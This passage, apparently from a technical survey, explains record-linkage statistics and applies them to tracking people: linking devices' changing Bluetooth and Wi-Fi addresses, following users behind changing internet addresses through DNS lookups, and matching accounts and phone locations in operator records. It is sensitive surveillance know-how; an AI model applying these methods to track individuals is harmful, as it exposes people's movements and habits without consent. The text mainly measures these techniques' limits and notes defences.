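P(match ranks first) = ∫ φ(x − 4.65) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. (This is the (N − 1)th moment of Φ(x), a special case of a result in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017).) Evaluating the integral numerically gives 97% for 100 candidates, 78% for 10,000 and 42% for a million.

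The decline is slow because the highest non-match score rises slowly as the number of non-matches grows. It is typically about 3.8 among 9,999 non-matches and about 4.8 among a million. Since matches average 4.65, most of them score above 3.8 and somewhat fewer than half score above 4.8. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports another biometric test with the same logarithmic decline as the face searches described earlier.

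These success rates assume that the target is in the pool. If it is not, the top candidate is always wrong. Most open-set biometric systems therefore reject a top candidate that scores below a threshold, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*. Suppose again that only 1,000 of the 10,000 March users remain in April and newcomers replace the rest. Taking the top candidate for all 10,000 March users gives 778 right answers and 9,222 wrong ones.

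Combining ranking with a threshold works better. If the analyst accepts a top candidate only when it scores above 4.35, about 612 matches are right and 623 are wrong, and nearly all the wrong ones are for people who have left. Raising the threshold to 4.92 restores precision to about 90%, with 39% recall. When everyone is present, the combined method reaches 95% precision and 61% recall at 4.35, because a false candidate must score higher than the true match as well as the threshold.

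### Look-alikes in the tail

At a threshold of 4.35, precision depends on the highest-scoring 1 in 147,000 non-matches. A test on 10,000 non-matches is too small to show whether the tail of their score distribution is normal.

Suppose one non-match in a thousand is a look-alike, such as a housemate or someone with an identical phone and settings, and look-alikes score 3 on average instead of 0. A test of 1,000 non-matches at the midpoint would then show 10.8 errors on average instead of 10, too small a difference to notice. But a search among 10,000 people would include about ten look-alikes, each with a 9% chance of scoring above 4.35. False links per search would rise from 0.068 to 0.95, and precision would fall from 90% to 39%. The top candidate would be right 53% of the time instead of 78%.

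Small tests also tend to leave look-alikes out. Binette, York and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* for PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. They took an algorithm with a known precision of 52% on a full dataset, drew samples of inventors with all their records, and measured precision on each sample. The estimates were usually close to 100% and always above 80%.

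A false link joins records of two different inventors, so it appears in the sample only if both are drawn. A 1% sample of inventors keeps 1% of the true links but only about 0.01% of the false ones. That alone would raise the measured precision from 52% to 99%. Binette and colleagues correct for the sampling by comparing the sampled inventors with the links in the whole database, which removes nearly all the bias.

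Face recognition researchers have tried to model the tail directly. Pangelinan and colleagues describe work that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to estimate whether a top score belongs to the right person or a stranger. This is better than assuming a normal curve, but fitting the model still requires enough high-scoring strangers. The tail can also differ between targets. According to *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), people from demographic groups that make up much of the gallery get more false matches, so an average false positive rate understates their risk.

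### Blocking

*Blocking* means comparing only records that agree on something coarse, such as place or hour. Its original purpose was to save computing time, but it also raises prevalence. In Murray's test on artificial German records, requiring the same initials raised prevalence from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 372 without losing any matches.

In practice, blocking usually loses some true matches. Suppose blocking by place narrows 10,000 candidates to 100, and the true match is among them 95% of the time. If the remaining strangers are no more similar to the target than average, the top candidate is right in 93% of searches (0.95 × 97%), compared with 78% without blocking. At 90% precision, recall rises from 62% to 89%.

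However, strangers who share a place are often more alike than strangers in general. They may use the same networks, speak the same language and keep similar hours. If the 99 strangers in the block score 1 on average instead of 0, the top candidate is right in only 81% of searches. That is a small gain over the 75% for searches of the full pool of 10,000, which includes the same 99 people.

Blocking on a field also means that agreement on that field can no longer distinguish the remaining candidates. If 1% of strangers share the target's place, agreement on place has a likelihood ratio of roughly 100, and searching only that place cuts the pool by a factor of 100. Both use the same fact. If the score already includes agreement on place, every candidate in the block gets the same increase from it, and blocking adds no information about who the match is.

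No later step can recover a match that blocking has excluded. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person recorded as both Salomea Skłodowska and Marie Curie. No blocking rule based on names would ever compare the two records.

A common remedy is to block in several ways and keep any pair that passes at least one of them. In Murray's example, Jane Calder's surname appears elsewhere as Kalder, and Heather Porter's postcode has two digits swapped. Blocking on the surname's initial misses Jane and blocking on the postcode misses Heather, but keeping pairs that agree on either one catches both. Pavani and colleagues similarly added exact matches on identifiers to a search based on learned similarity, using 5 million records. The share of true matches kept rose from 97.8% to 98.1%.

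Some data have no field reliable enough to filter record pairs by. The California voter lists that McVeigh and colleagues linked held more than 260,000 records each, and transcription errors affected every useful field. The researchers therefore compared records to find the groups in which the right links were unclear, and concentrated the computationally intensive part of the analysis on those groups.

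### One-to-one assignment

Deciding each pair separately can produce contradictions. Suppose March records A and B have these weights with April records C and D:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8.5 | 2 |

C is the best candidate for both A and B. If nobody has more than one record in a log, at most one of these links can be right. *One-to-one assignment* selects the set of links with the highest total weight in which no record appears twice. Linking A to C and B to D gives a total of 11, while linking A to D and B to C gives 16.5. The method therefore selects the second set, even though C is A's best candidate.

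Matthew Jaro proposed this method in 1989, and standard algorithms can find the best assignment efficiently. In *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, Sadinle shows why it makes sense to add the weights. If the comparisons are independent given the true matches, the probability of the data is the product of m(γ) over the linked pairs and u(γ) over all the others. Dividing by the product of u(γ) over all pairs, which is the same for every assignment, leaves the product of the likelihood ratios m(γ)/u(γ) over the linked pairs. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the linked pairs' weights, so the assignment with the highest total weight makes the data most probable.

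This calculation does not account for how many people appear in both files. As McVeigh and colleagues describe it, Jaro's procedure matches every record in the smaller file to one in the larger file, then drops the links whose weight is below a threshold. Without the threshold, everyone who appears only in the smaller file would be falsely matched.

Restricting matches to one-to-one is valid only if each person has at most one record per file. A cleaned census may come close to this, but a log of devices does not, because many people own a phone, a laptop and a tablet. Someone with two records in March and three in April accounts for six matching pairs, and a one-to-one assignment can keep at most two of them. The restriction is reasonable when the aim is to follow a single device that uses one address at a time, because each address then has at most one immediate successor.

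### Chaining links

If people can have any number of records, the result should be one group of records per person. The simplest way to form these groups is to chain the links. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group, even if the model never compared A with C, or compared them and classified them as different people.

Pavani and colleagues at Walmart show how chaining can go wrong with restaurant records. One record describes a Sakura Sushi in Portland, another describes a Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and a third contains only the name. The model links the third record to both of the others because nothing in it conflicts with either. Chaining these links then merges the two restaurants into one cluster.

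In a large population, false links can merge most of the records. Take N records, each from a different person, and suppose that each pair has an independent probability f of a false link. Each record then has about Nf false links on average, each linked record leads to about Nf more, and so on. These chains soon die out if Nf is below one, but if it is above one, some keep growing until they run short of new records.

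Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1960 that the change is abrupt. Krivelevich and Sudakov (2012), in *The phase transition in random graphs*, give a short modern proof. Just below Nf = 1, the largest group grows only with the logarithm of N, while just above it a giant group contains a fixed share of all records. With c = Nf, that share is the positive solution β of

1 − e^(−cβ) − β = 0

as stated in *A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability* (2021).

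In the normal-score example with 10,000 records, the midpoint threshold gives each record an average of c = 100 false links, and chaining puts nearly all the records into one group. Raising the threshold to 4.35 cuts c to 0.068, but c grows with the number of records and reaches the critical value of 1 at about 147,000. At 200,000 records, the largest group contains 48% of them, and at a million it contains 99.9%. True links lower the critical number of records. If everyone has two records and the model links them correctly, a false link to either record connects to both, which halves the critical number to about 73,000.

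If everyone has two records and recall is close to 100%, each record has one true link and Nf false ones. The critical point is then Nf = 0.5, which corresponds roughly to a precision of 67%. Pavani and colleagues concluded from their experiments that chaining is safe when precision before chaining is above 90% and creates enormous groups when it is below 50%. On the 5 million records, where precision was 50% before chaining, chaining reduced the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.667 to 0.002.

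A set of geographical settlements in their data is an exception. Its precision before chaining was 99.4%, yet chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 by joining similar places. The threshold of Nf = 1 assumes independent errors, but errors among look-alikes are concentrated in the same parts of the data.

Bitcoin is an example on a much larger scale. A payment often leaves a surplus, which returns to the payer at a new address. Anyone who recognises this *change address* can link it to the payer's other addresses. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) trained a classifier to tell which of a payment's two outputs was the change, and chose a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.044%. They applied it to about 300 million transactions, where even that rate would mean more than 100,000 false links. Chaining the links together produced one group of 223.9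 million addresses. It included addresses belonging to 113 of the 273 exchanges, gambling sites and other services that the researchers could identify.

They avoided this by also using evidence against a link. If an output is almost certainly a payment to someone else, the payer and the recipient must stay in separate groups. With this rule, they found only seven cases in which two of the known services had merged. Looser thresholds still led to more of these cases, with 12 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 60 at 1%. The rule can also block correct mergers, because a user may send money to another address of their own.

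### Correlation clustering

Suppose one false link joins two people with five records each. There are 25 pairs with one record from each person, and chaining uses only the one that the model linked. If the model's false positive rate is 1% and its errors are independent, it would probably reject the other 24.

*TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) uses such contradictions to find false links. It runs the model on pairs that chaining joined only indirectly, and sends the groups with the most rejected pairs for checking first. Pavani and colleagues check before merging groups. They compare up to three records from each group, and a single clear conflict stops the merge. On the 5 million records, this kept F1 at 0.667.

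*Correlation clustering* gives each pair of records a positive value if they seem to belong together and a negative value if they do not. It then looks for the grouping with the highest total value inside the groups, without needing to know the number of groups in advance. In the example, if every link counts as +1 and every rejection as −1, keeping the two people apart gives 10 + 10 = 20, since each group of five contains ten pairs. Merging them adds one false link and 24 rejections, which lowers the total to 20 + 1 − 24 = −3.

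This protection depends on how many records each person has. With two records each, only three pairs contradict a false link between two people, and with one record each, none do, so the false link remains. The method can also fail for housemates, even if they have many records, because their records may resemble each other in most of the 25 comparisons.

Presberger, Männel and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Learning and Correlation Clustering for Sequences of Network Telescope Data*, applied correlation clustering to traffic from machines that scan the internet. They trained a neural network to give similar representations to traffic from the same address, then clustered 10,000 short sequences, half of which came from known scanning organisations. For addresses the network had not seen in training, 80% of the labelled pairs that the clustering grouped together belonged to the same organisation,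 and it grouped together 80% of all labelled pairs from the same organisation.

The published rates imply that about a fifth of the labelled pairs were matches and the false positive rate was about 5%. If only 1 in 10,000 pairs were a match, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.15%. The experiment shows that the method can recover a small number of large groups, which is much easier than separating thousands of users with a few records each.

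Health records are closer to that harder task. Lauren and colleagues compared chaining with other ways of grouping 6.9 million records from South Africa's HIV laboratory tests. They checked the results against national identity numbers, which were available for 15% of the records. The best result came from the Leiden algorithm with a scoring rule much like that of correlation clustering, which keeps a group together only if there are enough strong links among its members. Compared with chaining at its best threshold, Leiden closed 58% of the gap between the matches chaining found and the most that blocking allowed, but removed only 17.5% of the avoidable false links. Chaining needed a strict threshold to prevent false mergers, while Leiden could accept weaker links where the surrounding records supported them.

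## Recognising Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices after their addresses change

Phones, watches and wireless earbuds broadcast short radio messages, even when idle, so that other devices can find them. Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues counted 872 Bluetooth messages a minute from an iPhone and 77 from a pair of Bose headphones (*Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices*). Each message carries the sender's address. If that address never changed, anyone with a few receivers around a city could record where the device's owner went.

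Manufacturers therefore make the address temporary. Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power form of Bluetooth that these devices use, has supported this since 2010. The device broadcasts under a random address, which it typically replaces every 15 minutes. The owner's other devices hold a key that lets them recognise each new address, while a stranger sees only an unfamiliar number. Phones also use temporary addresses for *probe requests*, the messages they send when looking for Wi-Fi networks. Apple introduced these temporary addresses in 2014, and other manufacturers adopted them more slowly.

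The address is only one part of a message. A Bluetooth broadcast can also contain the device's name, the services it offers and data in the manufacturer's own format. A Wi-Fi probe request lists the radio features the phone supports. Much of this content stays the same when the address changes. An observer can therefore treat each temporary address as a separate record and use the rest of the message as evidence for linking it to others. Two addresses are a match if the same device used both.

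### Training a classifier on one device

*Learning to Link* (Alghamdi, Verna and Mellia, 2026) tested whether standard machine learning could link a device's changing addresses without expert knowledge of Bluetooth. Half of the 14 target devices were earbuds or headphones, and the rest included two phones, a smartwatch and a tracker tag. The researchers recorded three of the targets in their lab, and students recorded the other 11 wherever they were. Each recording lasted at least half an hour, during which the target used three or more addresses.

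For each target, the researchers trained a separate decision tree, a classifier that sorts messages through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained it on the target's messages from two address periods, mixed with messages from other devices, and tested it on the target's remaining addresses. The input was mostly three-byte fragments of the message content, with no explanation of what they meant. The researchers added traffic from 50 unrelated addresses, drawn from a collection of 3,884, to each test period.

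On average, the trees recognised 98.6% of the targets' messages, and 91.4% of the messages they attributed to a target came from it. Alghamdi and colleagues blamed the lower precision largely on the number of negatives. Fifty other devices send several thousand messages, so even a very low false positive rate produces a noticeable number of errors. Adding more unrelated devices to the training data did not clearly help, and the researchers concluded that the remaining errors came from particular messages that resembled the target's.

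Someone tracking a device needs to recognise addresses rather than single messages, so the researchers linked an address to the target if the tree attributed more than 80% of its messages to the target. With this rule, they found all the targets' addresses and wrongly linked 11 of 2,904 others, a false positive rate of 0.38%.

That rate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose 80% after seeing how the test addresses scored. Their labelling method could also hide some errors. They counted an address as the target's if more than half of its messages had exactly the same content as messages a paired device had received from the target. If a neighbour's earbuds had broadcast identical content, the researchers would have labelled them as the target and counted linking them as a success. However, the only accidental matches they noticed involved a single message each.

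They also tried exact matching, a cruder method that attributes a message to the target only if its entire content is identical to that of a message from the training periods. With the same 80% rule, it found only 35.2% of the targets' addresses, because parts of the content often change. But its false positive rate was 0.037%, about a tenth of the tree's, so each link it makes is stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio is about 950 for a link from exact matching and about 260 for one from the tree.

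This comparison is fragile because the 0.037% rate comes from about one false address in some 2,900, and one more pair of identical earbuds in the test could have changed the result. A single error is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.19% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and at that rate an exact match would be weaker evidence than a link from the tree.

### From 50 addresses to 10,000

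The test had 50 other addresses in each period, about as many as an observer might pick up in a café. A railway station or a concert would have far more. If the target is present under one address and the tree always finds it, N other addresses add an average of 0.0038N false links to the one true link, so the precision formula reduces to 1/(1 + 0.0038N). The table applies the published error rates to larger crowds, and nobody has measured these results.

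| Other addresses | False links, tree | Precision, tree | False links, exact matching | Precision, exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 84% | 0.02 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 21% | 0.37 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 38 | 2.6% | 3.7 | 9% |

The tree is useful in the café. In a crowd of 1,000, it narrows the candidates to about five, including the target. That could still help an observer who can look for a familiar face, but not one who relies on the tree alone.

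If errors are independent, the tree would link at least one of 50 other addresses to an absent target 17% of the time. With 1,000 other addresses, that would rise to 98%, so a link would be almost no evidence that the target was there.

Eleven errors are compatible with a true rate from 0.19% to 0.68%, which puts precision among 1,000 addresses between 13% and 35%. This range also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold because one device may account for several of the 2,904 addresses.

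A thousand addresses also come from fewer than a thousand people, because each device uses several addresses over time. If 1,000 devices stay in one place for an hour and change address every 15 minutes, an observer picks up 4,000 addresses. If the target stays for the whole hour, four of those addresses are theirs, and precision remains 21%. If the target is there for only one address period, there is one true link and about 15 false ones, and precision falls to 6%.

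All of this concerns tracking a known target. The trees cannot discover users, because each must be trained on two address periods that the observer already knows belong to the same device, and user discovery aims to find such pairs. Alghamdi and colleagues suggest that future work could train a classifier for every device seen during an initial period. If 1,000 such classifiers performed as well as the trees on the same devices' later addresses, precision would again be 21%, but there would be about 3,800 false links instead of four.

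### Look-alike devices

The calculation for larger crowds assumes that every other device is equally likely to resemble the target, but evidence from Wi-Fi shows that this is far from true. In *Noncooperative 802.11 MAC Layer Fingerprinting and Tracking of Mobile Devices*, Robyns, Bonné and colleagues (2017) built a fingerprint from the technical fields of a single Wi-Fi message. Their data included recordings of 28,048 devices at a Belgian music festival. The share of fingerprints that were unique fell from 80% among 50 devices to 67.6% among 100, 33% among 1,000 and 15.1% among 10,000.

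Many people carry popular models that look alike, while some devices are unusual enough to stand out in a large crowd. As a result, far more devices are unique in large groups than would be if every pair were equally likely to share a fingerprint. Under that assumption, the result for 100 devices would imply a probability of about 0.4% per pair, close to the error rate of the Bluetooth trees. Only 2% of devices would be unique among 1,000, and practically none among 10,000.

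The precision figures of 21% and 2.6% are therefore averages that may fit few targets. If a quarter of targets account for all the false links, their false positive rate is 1.5%, and precision for them is 57% among 50 other addresses and 6% among 1,000. The tree might work well for the other targets, even in a large crowd. An average error rate understates the danger to people with unusual devices and overstates it for people with common ones.

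Published accuracies for Wi-Fi are often high. *Persistent Device Identity for Network Access Control* (2026) cites an accuracy of up to 99% for the system presented in *Bleach* (Mishra, Viana and Achir, 2024), which associates temporary addresses with devices. It also warns that such fingerprinting becomes less accurate as more devices are present at the same time.

*Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?* (Puig, Michaelides and colleagues, June 2026) shows how a high overall accuracy can hide complete failures. The researchers used probe requests from 22 phones by six manufacturers, merging recordings that an earlier project had made of each phone alone for 20 minutes. They gave each phone a fixed, simulated position within five metres of the centre and calculated how strong its signal would be at three receivers. Clustering algorithms then sorted the requests into groups, ideally one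 per phone.

The best algorithm put 89.6% of the requests in the right group. When Puig and colleagues gave each phone equal weight, however, precision was 72.4% and recall was 66.5%. They caution that the 89.6% figure can be misleading because some phones sent far more requests than others. Three of the 22 phones sent two-thirds of all the requests, and the algorithm grouped all of those requests correctly but none of the requests from five other phones.

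Two of those five were Google Pixel 3a phones, the only two phones in the data that shared a model. The algorithm merged them with each other and with a Xiaomi phone. None of the three reliably broadcast the list of radio features that distinguished most of the other phones. The simulated signal strengths should have made the task easier than it would be in a real crowd, because each phone stayed in its own fixed position.

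One identical pair among 22 phones is also too few for a realistic test. *MAC Address De-Randomization using Multi-Channel Sniffers and Two-Stage Clustering* (Baccichet, Innamorati and colleagues, 2024) added 11 phones to the same data, including four iPhone 11s running the same software. Methods that relied on the listed radio features grouped phones of the same model together. The researchers could separate some of them by the order in which each phone tried Wi-Fi channels, which may depend on the networks its owner has used before. This worked less well for certain iPhones, which sent only two to four requests at a time.

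In a later study from the same laboratory, *Compact Probe Request Fingerprinting with Asymmetric Pairwise Boosting*, Baccichet, Palmese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decide whether two probe requests came from the same phone. They tested it on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs from the 33 phones, and chose the threshold with the best trade-off between recall and false positives. In a crowd, non-matching pairs would greatly outnumber matching ones, so a usable threshold would have to be far stricter.

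If two devices broadcast the same content, no threshold on that content can separate them. *Handoff All Your Privacy* (2019) gives some idea of how common this might be. Researchers carried an iPhone 6S to several locations and recorded the Apple devices nearby. They could determine the hardware type of only 90 of the 465 devices, and four of those 90 had the same type as the iPhone they carried. At that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would contain about 44 look-alikes. If hardware type were the only evidence, about one link in 45 would be correct.

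The researchers also used a counter in Apple's messages, which lets an observer tell apart two phones of the same type. They concluded that someone who only listens can reliably recognise a less common device, a user targeted over time, or a device in a place with few other devices.

Tiny manufacturing flaws in radio hardware give devices fingerprints that can distinguish them even when their messages are identical. Givehchian and colleagues measured these flaws in Bluetooth signals in public places, with hundreds of devices nearby. They found tracking feasible, but reliable only for devices with very unusual fingerprints, and only when the device's temperature was fairly stable. In public places they could identify individual devices 40% to 50% of the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Your iPhone can be tracked via Bluetooth*. Different devices can therefore have similar hardware fingerprints,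 but those devices don't necessarily send similar messages, so an observer who combined both kinds of evidence should do better than with either alone.

### Following phones through place and time

An observer who monitors a device continuously has much less need of a fingerprint. If one address disappears and another appears a few seconds later in the same place, they probably belong to the same device, unless another device nearby changed its address at about the same time.

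*CROSSLINK* (Dutta, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to link addresses without using the content of messages. A phone has several temporary identifiers at once, one each for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the mobile network, and they change at different moments. When the Bluetooth address changes, the mobile identifier usually stays the same, so it can connect the old address to the new one. Google and Apple addressed a similar risk in their 2020 contact-tracing system by making the Bluetooth address change together with the identifier inside the message, but nobody coordinates the changes across a phone's different radios.

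CrossLink starts with a generous list of possible links, blocked by place and time. A new address can follow an old one only if it appears soon after the old one disappears, and close enough for a person to have walked there. CrossLink then removes every candidate that conflicts with the identifiers on the other radios. Each removal can settle other cases, so it repeats this step until nothing changes. It follows a link only when a single possibility remains.

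Dutta and colleagues simulated 512 pedestrians in 3.87 square kilometres of Monaco over two hours, with receivers covering the whole area. CrossLink reconstructed the complete path of 83% of the pedestrians, compared with 22% when it used Bluetooth alone. It did this without a chosen target or an earlier recording of anyone's phone, so this was user discovery, which the Bluetooth trees cannot do.

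Using all three radios helps more over several address changes than over one, because following a phone requires linking every change correctly. In the simulation, a phone changed its Bluetooth address every 11 minutes on average, or about five times an hour. The method correctly resolved 64% of these changes with Bluetooth alone and 95% with all three radios. If successes were independent, it would follow only 11% of phones through five changes with Bluetooth alone, compared with 77% with all three radios.

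The method avoided producing many false links partly because the simulated streets were not crowded. If the 512 pedestrians had been spread evenly, there would have been 132 per square kilometre, and a circle with a 30-metre radius, the range of a simulated Bluetooth receiver, would have contained 0.4 people on average. Pedestrians bunch together on streets, so the actual number of candidates was higher, but at a festival with one person for every ten square metres, the same circle would contain about 280 people. Dutta and colleagues found that tracing got worse as they added pedestrians.

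They also tested the method where location could not help, by keeping 12 real phones so close together for 40 minutes that any signal could have come from any of them. The method was given the matching pairs of Bluetooth and mobile identifiers from when the phones entered the group and from when they left it, and had to link the earlier pairs to the later ones. Using both radios, it resolved 71% of the Bluetooth changes and 75% of the mobile ones. These are good results without location, but the test had far fewer phones than a crowd would, and every phone that went in also came out.

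The 83% is closer to recall than to precision, because the measure counts correct paths but not wrong ones. This result also depends on accurate location measurements. In the main simulation, errors in measured distance never exceeded the method's tolerance. When the researchers added occasional large errors, like those caused by walls and reflections, the method reconstructed complete paths for only 0.9% of the pedestrians, because its first step had discarded true links. Raising the tolerance brought the figure back up to 61%, even though it let in many more false candidates.

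Changing all of a phone's identifiers at the same moment could make it harder to trace. In the simulation, 254 of the 512 pedestrians were still fully traceable when their phones did this every ten minutes, and 54 were when they did it every three minutes. Alghamdi and colleagues propose that personal devices broadcast less before a trusted device connects, or encrypt what they broadcast, so that the content reveals less.

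Without such defences, combining timing with content could link addresses much more reliably than using either alone. Suppose the target is among 1,000 other devices that each change address every 15 minutes, at unrelated times. If the target's new address appears within 15 seconds of the old one disappearing, only about 17 other devices will have changed address in that interval. Timing alone would then pick the right new address about 6% of the time. Adding the decision tree, with its false positive rate of 0.38%, would cut the expected number of false links to 0.06 and raise precision to 94%, from 21% with the decision tree alone.

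This calculation assumes that the observer hears every device without interruption and that look-alikes are rare. If 4% of the crowd carry a device that the tree cannot distinguish from the target's, precision falls below 60%. If the observer loses the signal for half an hour, every device will have changed its address, and all 1,000 will be candidates again.

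## Linking customers in network operators' records

A mobile or broadband operator knows which subscriber sent each message, so it can usually follow its own customers without linkage. Linkage matters to observers who see records without names. A company that answers address lookups for the public sees its users' internet addresses, which change, and a researcher may receive two sets of phone records with code numbers instead of names. These observers have much more data on each person than someone recording Bluetooth messages in a café, but they must also distinguish thousands or millions of people.

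### Browsing sessions behind changing addresses

Before a browser opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The server that answers, called a *resolver*, can therefore record nearly every site a user visits. It loses track of users when their own internet addresses change, which happened every 24 hours for Deutsche Telekom's home customers in Germany in the early 2010s. But people return to the same sites, and their software contacts the same servers every day. A resolver can use these patterns to link today's addresses to yesterday's.

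Herrmann, Banse and Federrath (2013), in *Behavior-based Tracking*, tested this on lookups from student housing at the University of Regensburg. Their data covered 3,862 students and 431 million lookups in May and June 2010. Each student had a permanent address, which the university's computer centre replaced with a permanent pseudonym. The researchers could therefore pretend that every address changed at midnight and check their links against the pseudonyms.

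The researchers counted each student's daily lookups of each site and gave less weight to sites that many students used. Their best classifier estimated each student's habits from earlier sessions and assigned each new session to the student whose habits made it most probable. Like Fellegi–Sunter weighting, this method multiplies the evidence from separate items as if the items were independent.

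In a controlled test with 3,000 students, every session had a match. With one earlier session per student to learn from, the classifier had a recall of 70.1% and a precision of 71.8%. With 18 earlier sessions, recall rose to 89.2%, but an observer who loses track of users every day would rarely have that many. With one earlier session, the classifier assigned about 30% of sessions to the wrong student, but each session had 2,999 possible wrong matches, so the false positive rate was only about 1 in 10,000. Pairwise accuracy was about 99.98%.

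Real users are not online every day. In a second test, Herrmann and colleagues followed all the students from each day to the next, with about 2,500 online on a typical day. In this test, a result counted as correct if a student was linked to the right session and no other, or if an absent student was linked to no session. The best classifiers first scored 74.4%, partly because they struggled with students coming and going. After the researchers pruned superfluous links, the best result was 85.4%. This figure includes correctly recognised absences, so it is not the precision of the links. The researchers also warned against extrapolating to larger groups, though they expected accuracy to fall slowly.

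Following someone for a week requires six correct links in a row. If each link had an independent 85.4% chance of being correct, an observer would follow only 39% of users for the whole week. *Tracked Without a Trace* (Kirchler, Herrmann and colleagues, 2016) used the same records to test how well an observer could follow everyone over longer periods without labelled sessions to learn from.

Kirchler and colleagues used a version of *k-means* clustering. It starts with cluster centres, mostly the sessions from the busiest day, and assigns each session to the cluster with the most similar centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its sessions and repeats both steps. Because each student has only one session a day, they also tried a rule that no cluster may hold two sessions from the same day. When a cluster breaks this rule, the method moves the least similar sessions elsewhere.

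They called a user *perfectly traceable* if one cluster held all of that user's sessions and nobody else's. With the one-session-a-day rule, these were the shares of perfectly traceable users:

| Students | Over 7 days | Over 56 days |
|---|---|---|
| 134 students online every day, clustered on their own | 96% | 84% |
| Students online on more than 70% of days, clustered with everyone else | 40% | 13% |
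| Students online on at most 40% of days, clustered with everyone else | 21% | 1% |

The full set had many more users than the set of 134, but it also had absences, so the difference can't be attributed to population size alone. Absences clearly matter, because a simpler method that linked each day only to the next lost anyone who spent a day offline. With that method, 93% of the 134 students were perfectly traceable over a week, compared with only 11% of the highly active students in the full set.

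Perfect traceability is also a strict measure, since one wrong session is enough to fail. Over 56 days, 73% of the highly active students had sessions in only a few clusters. A student with 50 sessions, for example, counted towards this figure if those sessions fell into five clusters or fewer. An observer could learn a great deal about such a student, although the clusters might also contain other people's sessions.

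Some students were easy to recognise because of a single unusual lookup. Kirchler and colleagues found 273 internet names that only one student looked up and that appeared in every one of that student's sessions. They included the names of students' own computers and of a server at another university that someone had forgotten to remove from their settings. In total, 103 students had at least one such name. Over a week, 59% of them were perfectly traceable, compared with 35% of the other students. However, a computer name that is unique among 3,862 students may belong to many of a public resolver's millions of users.

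Rare sites also helped in *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (Naini, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which matched the browsing histories of 121 people across two weeks and got 90% of them right. About 94% of the websites in the data had no more than one visitor. But when the researchers kept only the 60 most popular sites, they still matched more than half of the 102 people who had used the top few. Habits on popular sites therefore help with matching too, at least in a group this small.

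### Accounts in the traffic of two provinces

An operator can also see people logging in to different online services. In *Linking User Online Behavior across Domains with Internet Traffic*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to match accounts belonging to the same person across the messaging service QQ, the social network Sina Weibo, and the shopping sites JD and Taobao. They had a month of traffic from two Chinese provinces, covering millions of people on a fixed network in the south and a mobile network in the north.

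Qiao and colleagues reported that 89% of the links they declared on the fixed network were correct, as were 97.9% of those on the mobile network. These precision figures don't measure the share of all users linked correctly, and they apply only to pairs of accounts that had already passed several filters.

The researchers first removed accounts that were rarely active, and ignored internet addresses that more than 1,000 users shared at once. They then dropped pairs of accounts that shared no addresses during working hours or home hours, pairs that were usually at different addresses when both were online, and pairs with no device characteristics in common. They used a decision tree to classify the remaining pairs. If an account had several proposed matches on another service, they kept only the one with the highest score.

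Before this last step, the decision tree on the fixed network had an accuracy of 92%, a precision of 82% and a recall of 77%. These figures imply that about 20% of the tested pairs were matches, or four non-matches for every match. If two services have a million users each and everyone has one account on both, there are 999,999 non-matches for every match. This difference in prevalence must come from the filters and the choice of test pairs.

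The published precision of 82% should hold if the filters leave only four wrong candidates for each match in ordinary traffic. With 20 wrong candidates for each match, the tree's false positive rate of about 4.2% would lower precision to 48%. The published recall also depends on the filters, because it does not count matches they had already removed.

In some cases the researchers needed no model, because the traffic contained an email address or phone number that identified both accounts. Email addresses linked 29,417 pairs and phone numbers linked 118. However, fewer than 2.8% of the traffic records contained either.

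Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Physical World Privacy Leakage by Cyberspace Cookie Logs*, studied a similar problem in Shanghai, using November 2015 data on 32.0 million accounts across 3.4 million broadband connections. They looked for accounts that moved between connections in similar ways, for example from a home to an office and back. The operator surveyed 3,000 users about their accounts to check the method. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 0.45 to above 0.7, depending on the services involved.

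The average connection had 12.7 accounts, and the average account appeared on 1.3 connections. Comparing only accounts that had shared a connection could therefore reduce the candidate pool from millions to dozens. But people who share a connection often live or work together, and their accounts record similar movements. Wang and colleagues then analysed the movements of more than 10 million users. With F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.7, many of the linked profiles would probably have missed some of a person's accounts or included someone else's.

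Both systems read account names from unencrypted traffic, which has become less common. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of leading Chinese websites using encrypted connections rose from 14% in 2015 to 60% in 2019. Both systems' results therefore describe what operators could do at the time, and the same methods would find fewer account names in encrypted traffic.

### Phone locations in two successive weeks

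Encrypting web traffic does not hide a phone's location from its operator, because the operator has to know which antenna the phone is using. Naini and colleagues tested whether people's usual antennas were distinctive enough to link their records across two weeks. They used the calls of 46,986 Orange customers in Ivory Coast in April 2012, all of whom made at least one call in each week. The average customer used only 6.7 antennas.

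For each customer and week, the researchers calculated the share of calls made through each antenna, ignoring call times. They used one-to-one assignment to find the set of links with the smallest total difference between the two weeks. This linked 21.1% of customers correctly, compared with 78% for a random sample of 1,000 customers.

Unlike Kirchler's two groups of students, these two tests used the same method and the same kind of records, and every customer had a match in both. The larger population therefore explains the fall. Pairwise accuracy rose, from about 99.96% with 1,000 customers to 99.997% with 46,986, because the number of non-matches grew much faster than the number of errors.

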